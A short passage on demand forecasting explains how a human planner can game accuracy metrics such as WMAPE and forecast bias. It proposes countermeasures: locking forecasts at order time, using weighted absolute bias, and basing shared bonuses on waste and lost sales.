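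Such a planner can game each metric in the panel. Forecasting zero for the slow items can improve pooled WMAPE. The planner can also offset earlier errors in MFB late in the quarter. For example, a planner who has forecast 10 units too high in each of three weeks can forecast 30 too low in the fourth and report no bias. Under forecast value added, the safest course is never to adjust the forecast, even when the planner knows that a competitor is about to close.

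Locking the forecast on the day the order goes out prevents some of this, because later changes don't count. Weighted absolute bias makes it harder to neglect the slow items. If a company wants to pay bonuses, waste and lost sales are a better basis than forecast error, and sales, planning and purchasing should share the target. A sales team that inflates the forecast would then also lose part of its bonus because of the surplus stock.
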